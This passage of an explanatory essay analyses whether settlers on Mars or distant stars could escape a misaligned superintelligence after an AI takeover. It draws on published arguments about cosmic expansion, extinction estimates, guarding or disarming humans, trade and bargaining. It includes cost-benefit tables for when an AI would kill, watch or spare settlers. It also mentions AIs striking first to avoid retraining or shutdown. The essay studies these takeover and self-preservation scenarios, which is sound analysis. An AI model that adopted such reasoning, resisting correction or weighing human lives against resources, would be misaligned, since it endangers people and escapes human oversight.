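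This calculation covers only what physics allows. Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock or survive a collision with dust at half the speed of light. The pursuit formula also assumes that the pursuer knows where to go. Fugitives could turn after switching off their engines, and the pursuer might miss them by billions of kilometres. But the fugitives would presumably want to stop somewhere with energy and materials. Only a few dozen stars lie within the 12.5 light-years that the chase in the table's first row would cover, so the AI could send a probe to each.

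### When a lead becomes permanent

The universe is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Galaxies far enough away are therefore receding too quickly for anything that leaves Earth now to reach them, however long it travels. Toby Ord explains these limits in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), where he calls the region we can still reach the "affectable universe". *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives the calculation. Let a(t) be the size of the universe at time t compared with its size today. A traveller that leaves now and keeps a speed v relative to nearby galaxies can reach places that are today within a distance of

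R = ∫ v/a(t) dt

where the integral runs from now to the end of time. Because a(t) eventually grows exponentially, each later stretch of the journey covers less of today's map, and the total stays finite. For light it is about 16.6 billion light-years. Most of the galaxies in the famous Hubble Deep Field image are already out of reach, as the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) points out.

In principle, this can make a head start permanent. A pursuer that leaves T years after the fugitives has lost a little of its range, and the fugitives might end up in the part it has lost. Since the universe hardly grows in a few million years, the pursuer loses about vT out of a range of 16.6 billion light-years times v. Fugitives who keep going therefore escape for ever if

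1 − u/v < T / 16.6 billion years

With a 100-year lead, the fugitives' speed would have to match the pursuer's to within about six parts in a billion for the expansion of the universe to save them. If they travelled at 0.99c and the pursuer at 0.999c, they would need a lead of about 150 million years. Cosmic expansion can therefore turn a head start into permanent safety only for fugitives who are almost as fast as the AI or who left roughly a hundred million years or more before it.

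They would also have to travel beyond the Milky Way's neighbouring galaxies, because gravity holds this group together and keeps its members within each other's reach. The nearest large galaxy outside the group is about 6 million light-years away. At 0.99c, the trip would take 6 million years by Earth's clocks and about 850,000 by the travellers' own.

The same expansion would make it hard for an AI to control its own pursuers. Once a probe has gone far enough, its messages home will never arrive. If a civilisation expands at 0.26c, half of the volume it finally occupies is too far away to signal home. At 0.99c, about seven eighths is too far away. A pursuer sent that far would have to carry out its orders for billions of years without supervision, and the AI might not trust even a copy of itself to do that.

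### What colonists could do before a pursuer arrived

Being caught isn't the same as losing, because colonists would have time to develop too. Going further doesn't give them more of it. If they stop at a star D light-years away, the time they have there before the pursuer arrives is

T − D × (1/u − 1/v)

Fugitives travelling at 0.1c with a hundred-year lead would have about 66 years at the nearest star before a pursuer at 0.5c arrived, but only 20 years at a star ten light-years away. If the pursuer is faster, the time between the two arrivals can never exceed the lead. Colonists who mainly wanted time to build should therefore settle at a nearby star.

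A 66-year head start could help the colonists a great deal. If their industry doubled every 20 years, as human resources did in the earlier example, it would only grow tenfold in that time. But if they had brought machines that doubled every two years, 1,000 tonnes of equipment could double 33 times and weigh as much as an asteroid about 20 kilometres across. A small probe that arrived then would have to start from its own few kilograms or tonnes while everyone in the system looked for it. The same compounding that reduces a human lead on Earth would help the colonists, because they would have started first there.

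The pursuer would still have some advantages. It could do damage without landing, since one kilogram arriving at 0.5c carries as much energy as about three million tonnes of TNT. The AI that sent it could transmit better designs after it at the speed of light, so its technology needn't be out of date when it arrived. Light from a launch ten light-years away would reach the colonists ten years before a probe travelling at 0.5c, but less than four days before one travelling at 0.999c. And colonists could have machines that double every two years only if they had a capable AI to run them. To be safe from that AI, they would need either luck or a solution to the problem that drove them from Earth.

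If the colonists managed it, they could spread to other stars themselves. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, studied civilisations that expand towards each other across cosmological distances. Each stops expanding where they meet, so almost any civilisation visible from afar limits how far a younger one can go. An AI that let colonists reach that stage would permanently lose some of the space it might have taken.

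## Whether leaving distant people alone would cost an AI more than removing them

An AI that could reach settlers on Mars might not find the trip worthwhile, since they would use very little that it wanted and might be no danger to it. But killing them could also take little effort, and an AI that didn't care about people would need only a slight reason to do it.

### A gap in the sunlight

Some people who want AI to advance faster say that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky answered them with a sum. Suppose an AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and could leave a gap so that sunlight still reached the Earth. A planet of radius R at a distance D from the Sun intercepts a fraction of its light equal to

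πR² / (4πD²) = (R / 2D)²

The Earth's radius is 6,371 kilometres and it is about 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so the AI would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output by leaving the gap. Mars is about half as wide and 1.5 times as far from the Sun, so a gap for Mars would lose the AI about 0.55 parts in ten billion, an eighth as much.

Yudkowsky compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. The same fractions of that fortune are $77 for Earth and about $9 for Mars. Arnault could afford to give either sum to any stranger who asked, but he would still need a reason to, so the stranger shouldn't count on it. Even if Arnault gave $77 each to random causes until his money ran out, he would reach only about 2.2 billion of them. Far more causes than that are possible, so any particular one would probably get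 nothing.

One commenter on the forum essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* finds this comparison compelling but notes that the very rich sometimes pay for odd things, as when Jeff Bezos had Apollo 11's rocket engines raised from the sea floor. Another replies that humanity is a more conspicuous cause than any one stranger. That seems right, and it improves people's chances, but only if the AI gives to causes at all.

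People could also live on much less sunlight than the Earth receives. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about five millionths of that sunlight. Growing their food would take much more, though still a small part of the total. A Martian city with nuclear reactors might need no sunlight. The size of the solar system therefore matters very little. An AI could keep people alive even in a small one, but it would have no reason to give up even this little energy unless it cared about them.

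### What slight concern would buy

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) argues that a truly indifferent AI would kill everyone even if it had plenty of resources elsewhere. It could mine both the Earth and the asteroids. It would burn forests and animals for fuel as long as it got more energy out than it put in.

He also expects the Earth to freeze once the collectors surround the Sun. Whether it would freeze depends on where the AI puts them. Collectors have to get rid of their waste heat, and if they orbited closer to the Sun than the Earth does, they could send the Earth about as much energy in infrared as it now gets in sunlight. But crops can't grow on infrared, so most people would starve even if the Earth stayed warm.

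Soares compares people to horses. The number of horses fell sharply after the car arrived, and people keep many of the remaining ones because they like having them around. An AI that liked having people around might keep them too, but Soares doesn't think anyone knows how to build one.

Christiano replied that Soares should have put numbers on the argument. He guessed that killing everyone would raise an AI's eventual resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Most of the gain would come from saving time, because an AI that kept the Earth habitable would have to build its industry more slowly. He thought this might delay it by about a month.

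The expansion of the universe allows a rough check of Christiano's range. Delaying departure by T years shrinks the distance an AI's probes can eventually reach by a fraction T/16.6 billion, and the volume by about three times that. A month's delay therefore reduces that volume by about 1.5 parts in a hundred billion, which is within his range. Sparing a settlement on Mars would sacrifice even less, because the AI could develop the Earth and Mercury at full speed in the meantime.

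When so few resources are at stake, a very slight preference could decide whether people live. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature and helping others they will never meet. An AI might care at least that much about the people who made it. But it might instead dislike them slightly, and by Christiano's argument that could equally be enough for it to kill them.

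Soares answered that he had written only about AIs with no concern for people. He thinks that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as making it care properly. An AI might also value something similar to people and replace them with a version it preferred. He points out that humans who set out to preserve nature might change it a great deal, perhaps to stop wild animals from suffering.

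Most of the disagreement is therefore about what preferences an AI would have after training. Christiano thinks minds usually have messy preferences, so he can't see how anyone could be confident that an AI wouldn't care about people at all. This is a good reason to think it isn't certain that everyone would die, but it doesn't make survival likely.

### How many people might die

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to quantify these considerations in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). Assuming that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power, he estimates that, on average, about half of the people then alive would die as a result, and he puts the chance of human extinction within 300 years at about 25 per cent.

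Industrial growth is the largest cause. Greenblatt gives it a 15 per cent chance of killing everyone, perhaps by boiling the oceans. The takeover itself adds about 5 points, because killing people might be the easiest way to win. He adds another 4 for AIs that actively want people dead, or want to alter them so much that they might as well be. If humanity avoids extinction, he still expects about 35 per cent of people to die, so the average is

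0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

He thinks it about 85 per cent likely that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, but this might not be enough. An impatient AI might consider even a month's delay too long, and AIs racing one another might be unable to wait. Or an AI might never get round to saving people, just as people rarely get round to things they care about only slightly. An AI with slight concern might also wreck the Earth and keep its inhabitants in a shelter, where they would live much as the settlers on Mars already did.

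These estimates mainly concern people on Earth. Distance would protect settlers on Mars from some of the same dangers, but not from an AI that set out to kill them specifically.

One reader of Greenblatt's notes gives the example of an AI that cares slightly about humans, valuing each living human at 1 and each star it can use at 1,000. It would value a million settlers as much as a thousand stars, so it would leave them Mars. But the reader thinks training has only about a 1 per cent chance of producing such an AI. Even counting other reasons for an AI to care, such as trade with aliens, he puts the chance that it would at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Greenblatt's 85 per cent and this reader's 15 are both guesses, and they account for most of the difference between their forecasts.

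John Clark Levin, who replied to Greenblatt in 2026, expects either few deaths or near-total extinction. He doubts that people would sit quietly while the oceans boiled. He thinks they would fight, and either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to end the resistance. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

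Levin gives a 29 per cent chance that everyone dies or that a few survivors live as if in a zoo, an 8 per cent chance that between 1 and 99 per cent of people die, and a 63 per cent chance that fewer than 1 per cent die. He calculates that if an AI takes over, about 89 per cent of people would die on average. He seems to get this by dividing 33 (29 plus half of 8) by 37 (29 plus 8), which assumes that no takeover happened in any outcome with few deaths. His figure therefore appears to leave out a possibility that Greenblatt takes seriously, that an AI takes over and lets most people live.

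Levin's point about resistance also applies less to Mars. Settlers without weapons that could reach Earth couldn't join the fight, so the AI would have less reason to kill them for resisting. It might still see them as a threat because of what they could build later.

### The danger of a second superintelligence

Soares's second reason for an AI to kill people is that humans who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first even if the humans themselves never could. The AI could try to protect everything it owned against any such rival, but Soares thinks killing the people would be easier.

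This is a particular problem for a distant settlement, whose whole purpose is to be out of the AI's reach. Let p be the chance that the settlers build a rival superintelligence if the AI leaves them alone, and L the loss that the rival would cause. Let C be the cost of removing the settlers and V the value, to the AI, of leaving them alive, including anything it could learn or buy from them. Removing them pays if

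p × L > C + V

Here is an example with invented numbers. The AI expects eventually to control a trillion units of resources. A rival would take a tenth of them, so L is 100 billion units. The settlers have a 1 per cent chance of building a rival, so p × L is a billion. Sending machines to kill them uses 1,000 units, and the AI values their survival at a million, so C + V is 1,001,000. Because this is less than p × L, the AI kills them. It does so even though it values the settlers at a millionth of everything it expects to own, a thousand times the largest share that Christiano thought it would have to give up to spare humanity. It would leave them alone only if it put the chance of a rival below about 1 in 100,000.

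The result depends heavily on L. A rival that started in one Martian city, years after the first AI, might never catch up, and the first AI might defeat it with only a small part of its resources. If L were 10 million units instead of 100 billion, p × L would be 100,000 and the AI would leave the settlers alone. But the loss could be much larger if the rival sent probes to distant galaxies before anyone noticed, or helped another AI that was already at war with the first.

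C may also be larger than the price of the machines, because an attack might fail, and the settlers who survived would then have a strong reason to build a rival AI as quickly as they could.

### Watching or disarming the settlers

The AI could watch the settlers, or take away the computers they would need to build a rival, instead of killing or ignoring them. Suppose, in the same example, that watching them uses 10,000 units and cuts the chance of a rival from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million.

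| What the AI does | Direct cost | Expected loss to a rival | Value lost if the settlers die | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0 | 1,000,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Kills them | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Watches them | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 110,000 |

Watching the settlers is now the option that uses the fewest resources, so they live. But if the AI placed no value on their lives, killing them would take only 1,000 units, which would again be the least of any option. The settlers therefore still need the AI to value their lives, but the option of watching them lowers the value required from about a thousandth of everything the AI expects to own to about a ten-millionth. Greenblatt puts the chance of concern stronger than a thousandth at only about 30 per cent, but the chance of at least some concern at 85 per cent, so the option of watching people could save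 a great many lives.

Soares doubts that an AI could watch people without using a lot of resources, because they would keep trying to evade it. One of his critics replies that running several superintelligent guards for each person would take little energy compared with keeping that person alive. If that's right, any AI willing to let people have food could also spare the energy to guard them. Guards on Mars would have to act without waiting for instructions from Earth, but the settlers would be easier to watch than people on Earth, since they would live in a few sealed buildings.

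Disarming the settlers might be simpler still. An AI could destroy the settlement's chip factories and largest computers and leave the people in place, much as Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 because it feared what Iraq might build. However, the settlers would need some computers to run their air supply, so an AI that was careless about which ones it destroyed could kill them anyway.

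Settlers who lived under guard would have survived but lost control. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that all humanity will likely end up the same way if AI development continues on its present course. It compares people to a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Humans who discovered one probably wouldn't want it to die out if they could save it safely and with few resources, and an AI trained on human writing might feel the same about humans. The essay predicts that people will live well on their small share of resources but never get much more.

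A commenter objects that this outcome is very fragile because the AI would let people die if it valued them slightly less and share power with them if it valued them slightly more. In the example, the range of values that lead to this outcome seems wider. Watching the settlers takes just as much whether the AI values their lives at a ten-millionth of its resources or at a tenth. It would free them only if it also valued their freedom, and by enough to outweigh the danger of a rival.

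### Trade

People could also give an AI a selfish reason to spare them by being useful. Even someone who is worse at everything can have something to sell, and *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) explains this with the example of a lawyer and an accountant. Alice, the lawyer, earns $1,000 an hour and could do her tax return in half an hour. Betty, the accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Half an hour of Alice's time is worth $500, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty. Economists say Betty has a comparative advantage in tax returns, because she gives up less than Alice does by preparing one.

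An AI might hire people for the same reason. Salib and Goldstein imagine one that wants only to discover prime numbers. It is better than people at repairing its computers, but it would rather spend its time on primes, so it gives people a vaccine formula in return for the repairs. They admit that the comparison with Alice is imperfect, because her hours are limited and an AI can copy itself. The copies would still need chips and electricity, so people could keep the work as long as they cost less than a robot and a copy to run it.

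Yudkowsky objects that comparative advantage shows that two parties can gain by trading, but not that either gains more by trading than by taking the other's property. Europeans could have grown richer by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land, but they often took the land because it was worth more to them than the trade. The theory also doesn't guarantee that a worker can earn enough to live on. When people no longer needed horses to pull carts, for example, the work horses could still do was often worth less than their upkeep.

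Suppose a person's work is worth $20 a day to an AI, and the AI could earn $500 a day from the land and energy that keep the person alive. The AI gains from trading with the person, as the theory predicts, but it would gain 25 times as much by taking the land and energy.

An AI would have less reason to remove settlers on Mars. A city of 100 square kilometres covers less than a millionth of the planet, and an AI that wanted land could easily build somewhere else. But the settlers would also have very little to sell. Goods would take months to reach the Earth. Information would take only minutes, but a superintelligence would be even less likely to need that from them.

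Greenblatt and Christiano also consider whether an AI might keep humanity alive because it expects to meet aliens who care what happened to humanity and would pay the AI for preserving it. Soares agrees that an AI might save copies of people's brains to sell to such aliens, but the people would have died first. Nobody knows whether these aliens exist or what they would pay, so this is a weak reason to expect an AI to spare humanity.

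### When bargaining fails

Two sides with nothing to trade can still gain by not fighting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) applies a standard model of war to people and AIs. The two sides dispute resources worth 1 in total. War destroys a fraction d of them, and the winner takes the rest. If side A wins with probability w, war is worth w(1 − d) to A and (1 − w)(1 − d) to B. These add up to 1 − d, so peace leaves an extra d for the two sides to share. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources, each expects 0.4 from fighting, and both do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than 0.4.

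The model allows for a deal even when one side is almost certain to lose a war. Suppose an AI is 99.9999 per cent certain to win a war for Mars, and the war would destroy only a millionth of the planet's value. The AI should be willing to give up about two millionths of Mars to avoid the war. That is about 290 square kilometres, more than enough for the settlers' city.

But Goldstein has in mind AIs whose power is roughly comparable to humanity's, and he doesn't claim that the model works for such unequal opponents. He notes that people who step on anthills don't negotiate with the ants. When the stronger side would lose almost nothing by fighting, negotiating a treaty could use more resources than the treaty saved.

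Even well-matched opponents can fail to agree on a settlement, because both may expect to win. If A thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, B thinks it has a 60 per cent chance, and war would destroy 20 per cent of what they are fighting over, A won't accept less than 56 per cent of the total and B won't accept less than 48 per cent. Those shares add up to 104 per cent, so no split can satisfy both. Goldstein thinks people and AIs are especially likely to disagree about who would win, because they have never fought a war with each other, scores on AI tests are a poor guide to the outcome, and each side would have an incentive to bluff.

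The AI and the distant people may also be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. If the AI keeps getting stronger, it will be able to demand better terms later, whatever it agrees to now. People might therefore attack while they still have a chance, and the AI, expecting this, might attack first. Some deals make the problem worse by giving the AI more power. Settlers who handed over their best computers in exchange for peace would be less able to resist the next demand.

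Goldstein's last worry is that a war might have no natural limits. Human enemies can sometimes keep a war small by stopping at an obvious line, such as a coast, or by sparing each other's cities. An AI may have no cities or civilians for humans to spare in return, and its data centres may be in human cities. In a war between planets, the space around Mars would at least be as clear a boundary as any coast.

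Salib and Goldstein suggest that AIs would have more reason to keep the peace if the law let them make contracts, own property and sue. A company can now switch off or retrain an AI whose goals it dislikes, so an AI that wants to keep its goals has a reason to strike first. In their illustration, each side gets 3,000 if both leave the other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack even though both would prefer peace. If they could also trade, and each trade were worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades each would have more than it could have gained by attacking.

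They say that if the two sides cared less about later trades, they would need more of them. But an impatient AI might never gain enough from trade. If each trade is worth a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, an AI that discounted the future by more than about 20 per cent a year would gain more by attacking than by trading forever.

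In support of the general idea, Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading have less religious violence today. But neither group could easily have destroyed the other and replaced everything it sold. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail if people had nothing left that AIs wanted, and that an AI strong enough to overpower humanity reliably might have no need to bargain. Contracts could therefore help to keep the peace while AIs were still roughly as powerful as people, which might give a settlement time to become established. They would help least against an AI that could reliably overpower humanity, which is the kind the settlers feared most.

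### Space for AIs, Earth for people

If people and AIs can't live together safely, they could live apart. The usual suggestion is that AIs take space and humans keep the Earth. Goldstein suggests a smaller separation, with people giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica. The two sides would then have a border to defend, and a dispute over it might not grow into an all-out war.

The longer an AI waited before leaving the Earth to people, the less it would give up by doing so. The Earth has only about three millionths of the solar system's mass, but nearly all the rest is in the Sun and the giant planets. The Earth has about half the mass of the four rocky planets, and at the start it would have nearly all the factories too. An AI that agreed to leave early would therefore give up a great deal. If it waited until its industry in space could run without help, it would give up very little, but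 by then it might be strong enough to keep the Earth as well.

After that, people would have no obvious way to hold the AI to the agreement. It could surround the Sun with collectors without landing on the Earth, and Soares points out that it doesn't have to choose between the Earth and everything else. The plan works best with an AI that already cares enough about people to keep its word, and such an AI might have spared them without a treaty.

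The people left on Earth might not keep their side of the bargain either. Yudkowsky points out that if an AI escaped and lived quietly on its own, the company that made it would count it as a failure and build another. The new AI could become a rival to the one that left. The departed AI would probably insist on inspecting Earth's data centres, and people would have to either allow this or give it a reason to come back.

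The division would also be awkward for anyone who had already moved to Mars, because they would be living in the AIs' half of the solar system and the treaty might require them to return to Earth.
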